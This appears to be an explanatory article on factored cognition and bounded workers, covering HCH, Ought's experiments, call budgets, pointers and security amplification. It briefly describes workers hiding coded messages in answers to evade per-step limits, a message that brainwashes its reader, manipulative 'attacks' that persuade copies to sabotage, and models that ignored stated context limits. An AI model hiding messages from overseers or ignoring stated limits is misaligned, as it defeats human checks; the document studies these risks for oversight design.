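# Time, context and workspace limits on workers in task-decomposition experiments

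## What a bounded worker is and why experiments need one

Factored cognition is a way of solving a problem by splitting it into small, mostly self-contained pieces and giving each to a worker who does not see the whole. The workers may be people or language models. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and owes most to Paul Christiano. Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, began building tools for it in 2018 and later ran experiments with human participants. More recently, several groups have built systems in which a language model passes subtasks to fresh copies of itself. Nobody knows in advance which hard problems can be split this way. To find out, an experimenter has to limit how much each worker may do, and a person or model working under such limits is called a bounded worker. The limits may apply to working time, the amount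 of text read or written, or the right to delegate.

*Factored Cognition*, Ought's introduction to the project, begins with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes at a computer. You can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations. But if you have never heard of supersymmetry, you probably can't learn enough in that time to explain what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Suppose that during your 15 minutes you may also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you see its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of you. Each copy could then get 100 assistants too, and so on. If this continues without end, the result is Christiano's HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH").

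You and your 100 assistants, at 15 minutes each, put in about 25 hours between you. With a second layer of assistants there are 10,101 of you, and the total is about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A physics student who studied for that long would learn a good deal of field theory. The experiments are about whether 10,101 people who have never heard of the subject could do the same in 15 minutes each. This is much less obvious, because none of them ever has longer than that to understand anything.

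### One small tree

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the structure with a multiplication. The top worker gets the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and puts three subquestions to other workers:

```
What is 351 × 5019?                        1,761,669
 ├─ What is 300 × 5019?                    1,505,700
 ├─ What is 50 × 5019?                       250,950
 └─ What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019?    1,761,669
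```

Each line is a node, meaning one subtask in the tree. A node's workspace is everything a worker there can see and edit: the question, any notes, the subquestions asked so far and the answers that came back. Branching is the number of subquestions one node asks, here three. Depth is the number of levels of delegation below the top question, here one. If the worker on 300 × 5019 had asked somebody else for 3 × 5019 and then added two zeros, the depth would be two. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models to delegate, uses the same tree structure. Each node is one copy of the model working on one assigned task, and the model chooses how much to branch, down to a depth limit. In experiments with people, by contrast, several workers may handle one node in turn, each continuing from the previous worker's notes.

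A worker can answer "What is 50 × 5019?" without knowing that the answer will be used to compute 351 × 5019. But a subquestion such as "Was the plan a sensible one?" is useless to someone who has not seen the plan, so the person asking must either include the missing background or find a different question. Much of the difficulty of factored cognition lies in writing subquestions that workers can answer without seeing the larger task.

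### What an experiment can cap

Seven quantities recur in the experiments, and a cap on each rules out a different way around the decomposition.

| Quantity | What a cap on it prevents |
|---|---|
| Time per node | The worker cannot study the subject long enough to become knowledgeable about it. |
| Text read | The worker cannot take in the whole source document. |
| Text written | The worker cannot hand a long stretch of unfinished thinking to somebody else intact. |
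| Visible workspace | The worker cannot judge a step by looking at the rest of the tree. |
| Subquestions per node | The worker cannot grope towards an answer through endless follow-up questions. |
| Total calls to workers | The tree cannot make up for a poor decomposition by sheer size. |
| Depth | Workers cannot go on passing a question down without anyone answering it. |

Experimenters usually set more than one of these limits. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a setup in which a judge could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions. Ought (2020) showed each participant only one step of an argument and limited the argument trees to a depth of two. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave each copy of a language model a context of 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write.

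For some workers, a cap on one resource also caps another. A person with 15 minutes can read and type only so much, so a time limit also limits the amount of text. A language model can fill pages in seconds, so a time limit would hardly constrain it. This is one reason limits are often set in minutes for experiments with people and in tokens for experiments with models.

### What goes wrong without a cap

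A capable person given two weeks to work out how to invest $100,000 for the most social good will read, take notes, call experts and send back an answer. The answer may be excellent, but we can't learn anything about decomposition from it, even if the person delegated a few errands, because the understanding behind it was all one person's. The same is true of a small task with a generous limit. If the top worker can finish it alone, a good result is no evidence that the tree of workers below contributed anything.

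Language models often avoid dividing a task when nothing forces them to. Sandlund's models had two tools, one for reading a chosen stretch of a document and one for starting a fresh copy of the model on any subtask. Without special training, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B delegated only occasionally. Sometimes they read the entire document in one context, although their instructions gave a context limit shorter than the document. At other times they passed the original question unchanged to a copy, which then had the whole task to do. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the limit and assigned ranges of the document to its copies, but it created so many that a 100-question test cost more than $300, and it still overcounted. Experiments therefore need to enforce the limit, not just state it in the instructions.

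An enforced limit on each worker lets us attribute a result to the way the workers divided the task and combined their answers. Sandlund trained the small Qwen model to delegate and tested it on OOLONG-synth, a benchmark of counting and similar questions about long documents. On documents of 320,000 tokens it scored 0.470, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.479 with the full text in view. There were only 30 questions at that length, so the exact gap means little. But no copy of the small model could hold more than a fortieth of the document at once, so the score must come from how the copies divided the work and put the results together.

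Stopping a worker from passing on its whole task requires a different rule from stopping it from reading the whole document. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing what language-model agents keep in context, includes such a rule. To delegate, an agent must state which part of the work it is keeping. If it can't name any, the system rejects the call and tells the agent to do the job itself. Each level of nested delegation therefore has to shrink the task, so the chain must end. The rule does not cover parallel delegation, where an agent splits its work among two or more copies at once.

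A cap also has to be tight enough that one worker can't do the particular task alone. Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* proposed tests with this in mind, including questions about books, which draw on more text than one worker can handle, and exercises from a mathematics textbook, which rest on concepts that no worker can learn in the time allowed. Another of its criteria is that tasks be rich enough for the answers to visibly improve as the budget grows, since an experimenter would learn very little from a tree that does equally well with ten workers and a thousand.

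In Ought's first, informal trials, a single person worked through the whole tree and carried everything from node to node in memory, regardless of what each workspace displayed. Ought (2018) conceded that it should already have run basic trials with several people, and planned some with about five participants to learn "how much harder decomposition with true isolation is". A time limit on each node would not have fixed the problem with using one person, because a worker who spends 15 minutes on each of 20 nodes has still spent five hours on the task.

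### Reasons for keeping workers small

This explains why an experiment needs some cap, but not why anyone would want one as tight as 15 minutes or a few hundred characters. The literature gives several reasons, which don't fit together especially well.

Ought's main reason for limiting workers was at first machine learning. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* considers two direct ways of training a system on hard open-ended questions and finds problems with both. Training on pairs of questions and solutions can't go beyond the solutions people can write. Rewarding answers that look good to a human teaches the system to produce answers that look good, whether or not they are. People can, however, supply small pieces of work in bulk, such as judging whether two sentences imply a third or naming one way the first step of a plan could go wrong. These short pieces are also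 easier to learn from. When someone has thought for two weeks, the question and final answer reveal little of what happened in between, but when someone has spent a few minutes on a short workspace, most of what guided them is on the page, so a model can learn to imitate the step.

Ought had in mind a training method called iterated amplification, which Christiano and Dario Amodei set out in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). People first demonstrate very small tasks, and a model learns to do them. People then break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the model can already handle, and the combined answers are used to train the model to do the larger tasks directly. The cycle repeats with larger tasks. In every round the human does one bounded step of dividing and combining, so the method depends on such steps being enough. In the first tests, simple programs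 replaced the humans on five toy problems with known algorithms, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The trained model did about as well as one that had learned from the correct answers.

Another reason to bound workers is to make their work easier to check. Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, used the example of laser eye surgery in a 2019 talk. A layperson can't choose between an adviser who says that the risks outweigh the benefits and one who says that the operation will pay for itself in ten years, but can easily check a summary of the factors that ten Reddit posts mention. The hope is to break questions of the first kind into questions of the second. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a 2022 tutorial chapter with the same title as the project's introduction, applies this idea to language models by making the steps of the reasoning explicit, so that people can supervise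 the steps and not only the final result.

Ought raises a serious objection to this in its own taxonomy. Every worker may act sensibly on what they can see, so that no single step looks like a mistake, while the computation as a whole goes wrong and no one is in a position to notice. Small pieces make local errors easier to catch, but they may make it harder to catch errors in how the pieces fit together, and smaller pieces require more fitting together. One remedy in the taxonomy is to let workers ask questions about the tree itself, but Ought suspects that reasoning about a huge tree in small pieces will be hard for the same reasons that the original problem was.

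The reading limit in Ought's later experiments has a different purpose. Those experiments model a weak overseer, who must choose between the answers of experts who know more and have more time. Real cases are awkward to study, because the experimenter also needs to know who is right. So Ought created the gap artificially, by having the experts read a text that the judge does not. In one version Stuhlmüller described, participants became "experts" on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, by reading a long article about it. He hoped to widen the gap later, with experts who had read a whole book, or could use Google, or knew physics when the judge did not.

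Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, acknowledged that the limit on reading is artificial. He regarded it as a warm-up for the harder situation in which experts know things that they could not explain to one judge in any reasonable time. It is easier because a judge who may not read a record review could still understand it, and will understand any sentence that an expert quotes from it, whereas a judge who knows no physics may look at the decisive equation and learn nothing. The reading limit imitates a lack of access much better than a lack of comprehension, so success under it carries over only partly to cases where the judge cannot understand the evidence.

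Security is a further reason for small inputs, since a short message leaves less room for text that manipulates its reader.

These purposes can require different limits. Giving a worker 15 minutes and a browser suits the collection of training data, but the worker could read an entire album review in less time than that, which would leave no gap between judge and expert to study. A judge limited to 650 characters, with no time limit, keeps the gap. However, over several days of questions and answers, that judge may form a view of the case that is never recorded, and a model trained on the record could not learn to imitate it. Someone who only wants careful checking has reason to avoid a time limit, because the step should be small but hurrying the person who checks it has no advantage. The overseer experiments need to limit only the judge, because the experts' advantage is that they can read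 more.

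## A fifteen-minute worker in theory: HCH with a clock and a call budget

When Christiano named HCH, the arrangement in which copies of a person consult further copies without end, his definition did not say how long the person could work. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which he first put online in January 2016, imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh himself would if he had the machine. Christiano thought this the most precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment". An earlier version did specify a working time. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on how to interpret the concept, Christiano had defined his "considered judgment" on a question as whatever he would answer after a few days' work, with all the normal tools plus a device that instantly supplied his considered judgment on any other question.

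The definition is circular, and readers of the post soon asked what stops the recursion. If Hugh types every question into the machine, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. One reader answered that it depends on Hugh's habits, and that he should answer whatever he can and divide anything too complicated into simpler questions. To prove a conjecture, he might decide that three lemmas are enough and ask for each separately. The copy who gets the first lemma may need three more, and so on until a copy gets one he can prove directly. Hugh can also pass along a count of how many times the question has already been divided, or report that he made no progress.

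Another reader worried that more than one machine fits the definition. For example, a machine might return a message that brainwashes Hugh into giving that same message, and it would then have imitated him perfectly. Christiano conceded that if the chain of questions never ends, the definition doesn't pick out a single machine, and that someone would have to work to rule out the bad ones.

Rafael Harth, who has written at length about factored cognition, pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, written as HCH with subscripts h and t, where h is the person and t is the time each copy has to think. Nobody can run such a scheme, because it would need unlimited copies of a person, and time would have to stop for each copy while the copies it had consulted worked out a reply. But experimenters can try to approximate it. Harth thought it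 unclear whether any person exists for whom t = 1 hour would produce superintelligent answers.

A finite tree also needs limits on branching and depth. Another commenter asked what Christiano would expect from one day of thinking per person, with ten queries each and ten levels in total. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could use pointers (labels for data they can pass on unread). He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. If everyone uses all ten queries, the tree contains 1,111,111,111 people, and their days add up to about three million years. The commenter remained doubtful, because one day isn't enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus, and wanted to know what the people at each level would do all day.

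### Workers who can take a second question

In Christiano's original definition, now called weak HCH, a copy receives a question, returns an answer and cannot be consulted again. In strong HCH, you can ask a copy follow-up questions, and it remembers the earlier exchange. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) describes workers who can also communicate directly with each other and share an external memory. Most people mean the weak version when they write "HCH", but by the time of Zhu's FAQ, Christiano meant the strong one.

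Ought described how follow-up messages might work. When you create a worker, you get a label, say @1, for that worker before they have seen any messages. If you ask @1 for the size of a football field, the reply comes with a new label, @2, for the same worker after that exchange. "What about a soccer field?" makes sense only if you send it to @2. Both labels remain valid, so you can send @2 ten different follow-up questions, all starting from the same point. You can also include labels in a message, for example to ask one worker to set up a debate between two others and list their arguments.

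A real person can't return ten times to the exact state of mind they were in after a particular question. Ought solved this by treating the contents of the workspace as the worker's entire state. A different person answers each follow-up after reading the earlier exchange, so anything the previous person thought but did not write down is lost.

Using a new person for each message also keeps the time limit meaningful, because only the written record grows from one message to the next. If the same assistant answered every message, the top worker could send a hundred of them, each with its own 15 minutes, and that assistant would get to know the whole problem, like the single person in Ought's first trials.

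In theory, strong HCH can do much more. Zhu thinks that someone who doesn't know calculus would find it hard to build a rocket using weak HCH, but that in strong HCH the shared memory could hold the accumulated knowledge, with the people working on it like ants in a colony. He admitted to being somewhat confused about the details. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* states that if workers are programs that must finish in polynomial time, weak HCH can solve any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, and strong HCH can solve any problem that a computer can solve at all. These proofs assume workers who follow an exact procedure and never make a mistake, so we can infer little from them about what people will manage.

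### One call, a chain and a tree

Ought wanted a system that someone could build, ideally with a guarantee that some finite amount of work is enough for any achievable quality of answer. That requires saying what happens at every finite size. Ought's notation has two parts. H is a human worker who has 15 minutes, and f(x, n) is a procedure that takes a task x and may make at most n calls to H. In the simplest case it makes one call:

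```
f(x, n) = H(x)
```

This solves only what one person can solve in 15 minutes. The next idea is a chain of workers, shown here for three calls:

```
f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))
```

The formula reads from the inside out, so the innermost H works first. This worker gets the task, the number of calls still to come (2) and a placeholder instead of earlier work. The next worker gets the task, the number 1 and whatever the first worker left. The last worker sees a 0 and knows that their answer is final.

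A chain of 100 workers works for 25 hours in total, but each worker has to read the notes and write new ones within their own 15 minutes. If reading takes ten minutes, the chain has little more than eight hours for new thinking. Once the notes take all 15 minutes to read, extra workers add nothing.

The third form lets H call other workers, who can call others in turn:

```
f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)
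```

Here n limits the total number of calls in the tree. If we let n grow without bound, we get HCH. A tree can also do what a chain does, because a worker can put their notes into a subquestion and ask someone to carry on from there. Zhu uses this to explain the idea that weak HCH captures what a person would think after an arbitrarily long time, since one copy can make some progress on a question and pass it to another copy, who makes some more.

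A finite n also removes the circularity. A worker with calls left can consult only workers with fewer, and workers with none must answer by themselves or say that they can't. Once we know how H acts in each situation, we can work out every answer in the tree from the bottom up. No message can be its own justification, as the brainwashing message was. Passing a question on unchanged also uses up a call, so workers can't do it forever.

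### Twelve calls for one multiplication

Ought proposed enforcing the limit by giving each workspace its own budget, because the first subquestion might use up a single budget shared by the whole tree. When H asks a subquestion, she sets the maximum it may use from her budget. The answer comes back with the amount it actually used, and the system deducts that from her budget. Christiano had done the same in his implementation of ALBA, an early version of his amplification scheme.

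The multiplication 351 × 5019 shows how a call budget is divided. Ought did not specify a budget for this example, so the 12 calls used here are only an illustration. The top worker counts as one call, which leaves 11 to divide.

| Subquestion | Most it may use | Calls used | Left for the top worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 5019 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 50 × 5019 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

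The worker on 300 × 5019 receives a budget of five calls, including their own. They allot up to two of the remaining four to the question "What is 3 × 5019?" Another worker answers 15,057 directly and reports using one call. The worker on 300 × 5019 adds two zeros, returns 1,505,700 and reports two calls, including their own. The top worker therefore deducts only two calls from the budget, not the five allotted. The workers on the other two subquestions answer directly, using one call each. The top worker returns 1,761,669, and the whole tree has used five of its 12 calls.

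Because unused calls come back, the top worker can give the first subquestion a large allowance, as long as enough would remain for the others if the first used all of it. It is harder to judge in advance how large an allowance a question needs. Computing 300 × 5019 clearly won't take 50 workers, but it is much less clear how many a question such as "Which charities could use $100,000 well?" will take, because the person setting the allowance doesn't know the answer.

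Ought's partial remedy was a different design, in which workspaces stay open after they have returned an answer. Each question starts with the answer "I don't know", and workers improve the notes, the subquestions and the answer in small steps. Ought was unsure how budgets should work in this design. Its best guess was that a parent would give each subquestion a small allowance at first and could raise it later. A raise would mark the workspace as needing more work, and a workspace that did not need its whole allowance could return the rest. The first estimate would then not have to be right, but somebody would have to keep coming back to revise it.

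### What the clock does while a worker waits

So far every answer has arrived at once, but real people take time to answer. If H's 15-minute clock keeps running during the wait, a worker who spends three minutes writing a subquestion and reserves three to use the answer can give their assistant nine. If the assistant works the same way, the next worker gets three minutes and can't delegate anything. The whole tree has to finish in the time allowed to the worker at the top, which, as Ought noted, defeats the purpose of having subquestions.

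Ought listed three solutions. The simplest is to stop the clock while H waits for the assistants, but H can keep thinking about the problem during that time. If the assistants need two days, H has two more days to think, and the time limit does little to limit H's thinking.

H could instead write a short program in advance to combine the answers, and then leave. This works well for 351 × 5019, since the program only has to add three numbers. But H can't look at one answer before choosing the next question. On harder problems, much of a person's contribution is noticing an odd answer and changing the plan, and under this rule nobody returns to the node to do that.

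The remedy Ought preferred was to stop the clock and also replace the worker. One person works until the first subquestion goes out. When the answer arrives, another person takes over and works until the next subquestion, and so on. Nobody waits, so nobody gains thinking time, and each new worker can respond to what has come back. The price is everything that the previous worker had in mind and did not write down. Ought judged this "probably acceptable" if workers can add notes to the workspace. That seems a reasonable preference, since better notes can reduce this loss, whereas no amount of note-taking restores the time limit under the first remedy or the freedom to react under the second. (A language model doesn't have the problem, because a program can save its text and resume from there after any delay.)

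Replacing workers increases the number a tree needs. A node that asks its subquestions one after another needs one more worker than it has subquestions. In the multiplication, the top node needs four workers and the node for 300 × 5019 needs two. If each replacement counts as a call, the five nodes use nine of the 12 calls instead of five. In general, a tree with N nodes contains N − 1 subquestions, so it needs 2N − 1 workers.

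It also becomes unclear what the 15 minutes apply to. If successors share the time left on the stopped clock, a node gets 15 minutes in total, and someone who takes over with four minutes left may spend all four reading. If every successor gets a fresh 15 minutes, the top node of the multiplication gets an hour. Ought moved towards the second interpretation when it considered letting workers edit and delete a workspace's contents. It suggested giving each worker 15 minutes for a single action, instead of having one person take several actions in that time. Two experiments could therefore both use "15-minute workers" even though one allowed four times as much work on the same node.

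### Ten minutes or a thousand days

All this effort comes from keeping t short, and theoretical proposals differ on how short it should be. Christiano's first version allowed a few days, Harth reasoned about an hour, and Ought settled on 15 minutes. In his conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and early critic of the scheme, Christiano spoke of people who live for a single day. Yudkowsky (2018) explains this limit in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. As he understood it, the simulated people can't each run for a month because nobody could collect enough training examples. One example of someone thinking for a thousand days takes as much human time as 144,000 examples of someone thinking for ten minutes.

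This argument is about money, and it doesn't seem to apply if the model doesn't need long examples. Suppose a model gives the answer an average person would give after ten minutes' thought, and its operator can change the ten minutes to any other length, with the cost rising in proportion. Setting it to 1,000 days would cost the same as running 144,000 ten-minute workers and would require no decomposition, so there seems to be little reason to use a tree.

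One answer is that the setting may not work outside the range of the training data. A model that has learned the steps of multiplication on small numbers can multiply large ones, because the steps stay the same, but a model that has fitted a curve to data piece by piece goes wrong where there are no data. Long thinking could resemble either case. Someone in their second year on a problem may only be repeating the kinds of steps they took in the first ten minutes, or they may have reached states of mind that no ten-minute example contains. However, a model that simulated a brain moment by moment would do the same thing at every step, and might run for 1,000 days as faithfully as for ten minutes.

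The dispute depends on how long a person has to think before nothing new in kind happens, which nobody knows. If the answer is ten minutes, the long-running model and the tree of short workers should reach similar results. If it is several months, the model trained on short examples probably can't be extended to 1,000 days of thinking. The tree would be limited too, because none of its workers work long enough to reach the later kind of thinking.

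By keeping steps short, a time limit also makes the work easier to check, but only when combined with a rule that each worker answers the question asked and does nothing else. Without that rule, workers could hide coded messages in their answers and carry on a single line of thought across any number of ten-minute shifts.

For some problems, HCH plausibly delivers what a person would get from thinking for a very long time. Say you are choosing where to buy a house and would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods. With enough time, you would visit them all and check each for safety, price, things to do and so on. You could instead have many copies of yourself each check one feature of one neighbourhood, while other copies form an overall view of each place and compare the places in pairs until one is left. This works because you know beforehand what to look for, and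 what you learn in one neighbourhood hardly changes what you want to know about the next.

Zhu takes the idea much further, arguing that if weak HCH can emulate one person thinking for a long time, it can also emulate a team of such people, then a company made of teams, and eventually the intellectual work of an economy as large as that of the United States. Each later step follows easily from the one before, but the first is disputed because HCH is an endless hierarchy of people who each work for only a few minutes.

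Yudkowsky asked Christiano to consider workers who live for a single day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He challenged him to explain how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this method because, although acceleration gives people some idea of a second derivative, he could think of no everyday comparison that would let someone without real calculus use the method in a design. The workers might carry out the steps of a program that invented the method for them, but they would contribute no more to the invention than a dog trained to operate a computer. Their good intentions would not protect anyone, because they could not tell what the result was for.

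Christiano replied that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but that even people who each have only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. He thought amplification could handle tasks that seemed to him even harder than the one Yudkowsky had chosen. An experiment on Yudkowsky's task wasn't feasible in 2018, so Christiano proposed finding and testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. Both men thus treated how far intellectual work can be split up as an open question.

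### Harth's alternating and translation problems

Harth tried to say exactly what short workers lack by comparing a worker at the top of an HCH tree, who has an hour, with a single person who thinks about the same problem for a hundred years. Both break the problem into questions, and both can choose each question based on the answers so far. The difference must therefore lie in how often they can do this and in what they get back.

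His alternating problem is that a worker with an hour can switch between asking and solving only a few times, whereas the person with a hundred years can do it millions of times. How much this matters depends on how much progress each answer adds. Let d be the difficulty of a question and y the worker's progress, with the question solved when y reaches d. If each useful answer added a fixed fraction of d, then a fixed number of them would be enough to solve a question of any difficulty, and an hour might be enough time.

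Harth thought this was plainly false and gave three exercises to show it. If you have to write 1/(a + bi) in the form c + di, finding out how to make the denominator real almost solves the problem. In a proof about nilpotent operators, a topic in linear algebra, learning what "nilpotent" means is only a small step. If you have to decide whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, learning the smallest proven gap between primes is almost no help.

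He proposed that an answer adds a fraction c of the progress already made, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. Starting from y = 1, progress after k questions is then:

```
y = (1 + c)^k
```

Progress grows exponentially with the number of questions, and the hour limits k. The solitary thinker spends only a few seconds on each question and gains less from it, perhaps a thousandth as much in Harth's illustration. But the larger gain per question helps the worker with the tree very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. If c is 0.5 and the worker has time for 20 questions, y reaches about 3,300. The solitary thinker, who gains 0.05 per cent per question, passes that mark after some 16,000 questions, which take less than a day at five seconds each.

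On this model, the tree can handle every question up to some level of difficulty, because workers who get perfect answers to their subquestions can give perfect answers themselves. Above that level are questions that take workers more than an hour to understand, even with perfect answers to all their subquestions, and adding more workers below doesn't change that.

Harth saw no reason to expect a good reply if a worker tried to save time by asking the tree for the best subquestion. He thought finding the perfect questions should be about as hard as solving the problem, and that people usually find good questions by working through worse ones. In his own research, he often had to try answering a question before discovering that it made no sense.

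Ought's chain suggests a better reply. The hour limits how often one worker can switch between asking and solving, but not how often a series of workers can. If each worker writes down their progress and a successor continues from there, k can grow until the call budget runs out. The successor then needs the understanding their predecessor had reached, and how much of it they get depends on the notes. The alternating problem is therefore about as serious as Harth's second problem, which is about what notes can convey.

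This is the translation problem. An insight can move from one node to another only if one person puts it into text and another recovers it from the text. A worker who calls on a subtree that puts in 1,000 hours gets only a reply, without having done the thinking that produced it. Skills that people learn from a great many examples, often called intuition, can't be put into a reply at all. Discoveries also get lost on the way up. Someone working on one subquestion may ask another whose answer matters more to the original problem, but the person at the top never hears of it. Advice also becomes harder to get as the work proceeds, because "What is the best way to think about this?" is a complete question at the start but later has to include everything the worker has since found out.

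Strong HCH should help with the lost discoveries, because workers can return to earlier workers and ask for more. Harth accepted this, but didn't think it helped much with the other problems. He gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would fail to show a tree of people, each with at most 30 minutes and no knowledge of the subject, solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before working through the argument, he would have said between 50 and 60 per cent.

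Harth's pessimistic argument leaves out brute force, but defenders of HCH answer that brute force is a serious option at the sizes they have in mind. A tree in which every worker asks two questions, with 99 levels below the top, has about 10^30 workers. No one would run it directly, but each round of iterated amplification adds roughly one level, so 99 rounds would approximate it if the model imitated perfectly each time, and perhaps a hundred times as many if it didn't. A tree of that size could try an enormous number of approaches and keep whichever worked, so it need not resemble one person's thinking.

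This weakens Harth's argument less than it may seem from the numbers, because trying everything only helps if some worker can recognise the right approach within their hour. That may be possible for a proof that people can check line by line, but judging a plan or a new concept could take as much understanding as producing it. If a few dozen participants fail at a hard textbook exercise, as Harth predicts, that may not settle the matter, because a defender who appeals to size can reply that nobody expected such a small tree to succeed. If they succeeded, Harth would have been wrong by his own account.

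## Workers who see only a few words at a time: pointers and low-bandwidth oversight

In the chains and trees described so far, workers can use only text that somebody has written out for them and that they have time to read. This limits the size of the question. A worker asked to sort a list of a million items would have to read more than 1,100 items a second to finish the list in 15 minutes. A question about a novel fails for the same reason, since the novel is part of the question. Ought proposed getting round this with pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data. A worker can pass on a pointer without reading the data.

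### Hidden numbers and a book in single sentences

In the multiplication of 351 and 5019, the top worker asked somebody else for 300 × 5019. With pointers, she can put square brackets round the two numbers, and the next worker sees labels in their place:

```
The top worker writes:    What is [300] × [5019]?
The next worker sees:     What is #1 × #2?
```

This worker knows that the task is a multiplication, but not which numbers it involves. They can ask "Is #1 equal to 1?" and let someone else look. If the answer is yes, they can return #2 as the product without learning its value. They can also expand a pointer to see its value in their own workspace.

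Large data need several layers of pointers, so that expanding one reveals only a little. In Ought's example, a worker is asked to summarise a book and receives the whole text as #1. Expanding #1 shows the opening sentence of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, "Who is John Galt?", and a new label, #2, for the rest. Expanding #2 shows the next sentence and the label #3. The worker can stop at any point and ask someone else to summarise what remains. Answers can also contain pointers, so a worker can return an essay that nobody in the tree has read in full.

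Expanding a pointer takes reading time and fills some of the visible workspace, which has a fixed size. In Christiano's implementation, expanding a pointer or sending a message also used one operation from the worker's budget, and a worker with no operations left had to reply at once. Some limit on expansion is necessary, because a worker who can expand pointers freely can read the whole book. In its early internal experiments, Ought asked participants not to expand too many.

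There is another cost, which matters if the aim is to automate the work. A system can save every action that a worker takes and reuse it whenever the same workspace comes up again. If the worker acted without looking behind #1, the saved action is good for anything that #1 might stand for. If they looked, it is good only for the value they saw. Ought illustrates this with the length of a list:

```
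What is the length of list #1?
   Is #1 empty?                      No
   What is #1 without its first item?   #2
   What is the length of #2?         #3
   What is 1 + #3?                   #4
   Reply: #4

What is the length of list #1?
   Is #1 empty?                      Yes
   Reply: 0
```

A worker who has worked through both cases once has in effect written a program that measures lists of any length, provided the system can already answer the smaller questions. If they had instead expanded #1 and counted five items, their work would have given the system only that list's length.

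### One step of a Turing machine per worker

With pointers, a tree of workers can carry out any computation, even if each worker does almost nothing. To show this, Ought used the Turing machine, the simplest standard model of a computer. It has a tape divided into squares with one symbol on each, a head that reads one square at a time, and a current state. A fixed table of rules determines what to write on the square, which way the head moves and which state comes next.

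Suppose the machine has to add 1 to the binary number 1011 (11 in decimal). It starts at the right end in a state called "carry". A worker who sees a 1 in this state writes 0 and passes "carry" to the next square to the left. A worker who sees a 0 or an empty square writes 1 and stops.

| Worker | Symbol they see | State they receive | Symbol they write | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
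| A | 1 | carry | 0 | pass "carry" to the left |
| B | 1 | carry | 0 | pass "carry" to the left |
| C | 0 | carry | 1 | stop |

The tape now holds 1100, which is 12 in binary. Each worker saw one symbol and one word, with pointers to the squares on either side, and none needed to know that the symbols formed a number. Other computations take more steps, but each step can stay this small. A universal Turing machine reads its program from the tape, so one finite table of rules is enough for every program that any computer can run, and each worker has to look up only one line of the table.

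### Two expressions that automated all the others

Ought went some way towards demonstrating this with Affable, an experimental question-answering program that Derek Elkins wrote in the programming language Haskell. Affable saved people's actions and reused them, as in the list example. Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. In this notation λx.x is the function that returns whatever it receives, and λx.λy.x takes two inputs and returns the first. Ought reports that he asked "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for just two expressions:

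```
(λx.x)(λy.y)                  gives   λy.y
(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)         gives   λw.w
```

The subquestions and answers followed the CEK machine, an established step-by-step procedure for evaluating such expressions. After these two examples, and with no further human help, Affable could evaluate every other expression in the language, including expressions that loop forever and exponentiation with numbers encoded as functions. Elkins confirmed this by printing the saved actions as code and reading them.

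Two examples can be enough because a lambda expression has only three possible forms: a variable, a function, or one expression applied to another. The worker has to find out which form #1 has but can leave its parts hidden, so the same action works for all expressions of that form. The second example also covers a case missing from the first, where both x and y have values by the time the worker has to look up x, and the worker must pass over y to find x.

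The lambda calculus can express anything a Turing machine can compute, so a finite number of small human actions was enough, in principle, to automate every program. But Elkins knew the CEK machine before he started. He showed that workers who each do a small step can carry out a procedure somebody already has, and universality guarantees no more than that. If a tree of such workers fails at a problem that some program can solve, it fails because no one in the tree found the program. Yudkowsky's comparison with a dog trained to operate a computer was about this difference between carrying out a program and finding one.

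The result also does not account for time or errors. Sorting a million items takes roughly 20 million comparisons. At a minute each, that is about 170 years of full-time work for one person, and a Turing machine would take far longer because it has to move along the tape one square at a time. Saved actions can automate the repetitive part once someone has supplied a sorting procedure. A worker who does each step correctly 999 times in 1,000 has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

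### Checking every message that could mislead a worker

The reason to limit workers to a few words at a time is security. Sorting a long list requires pointers, but not such a strict limit. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group of copies of himself who all honestly try to help. A copy might occasionally fail at random, say on one day in a million, and the group can guard against this by having several copies check one another. These checks don't protect against a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work, because the same argument will persuade the other copies too. Christiano calls a sequence of messages with this effect an attack, and security amplification is his term for the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

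His hope depends on attacks having to be fairly complicated. Suppose we could measure the complexity of a question, and the group could break every complicated question into simpler ones until it reached some basic level. If the simplest attack on a person is more complicated than the questions at that level, no member of the group has to read an attack, even if the original question contained one. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

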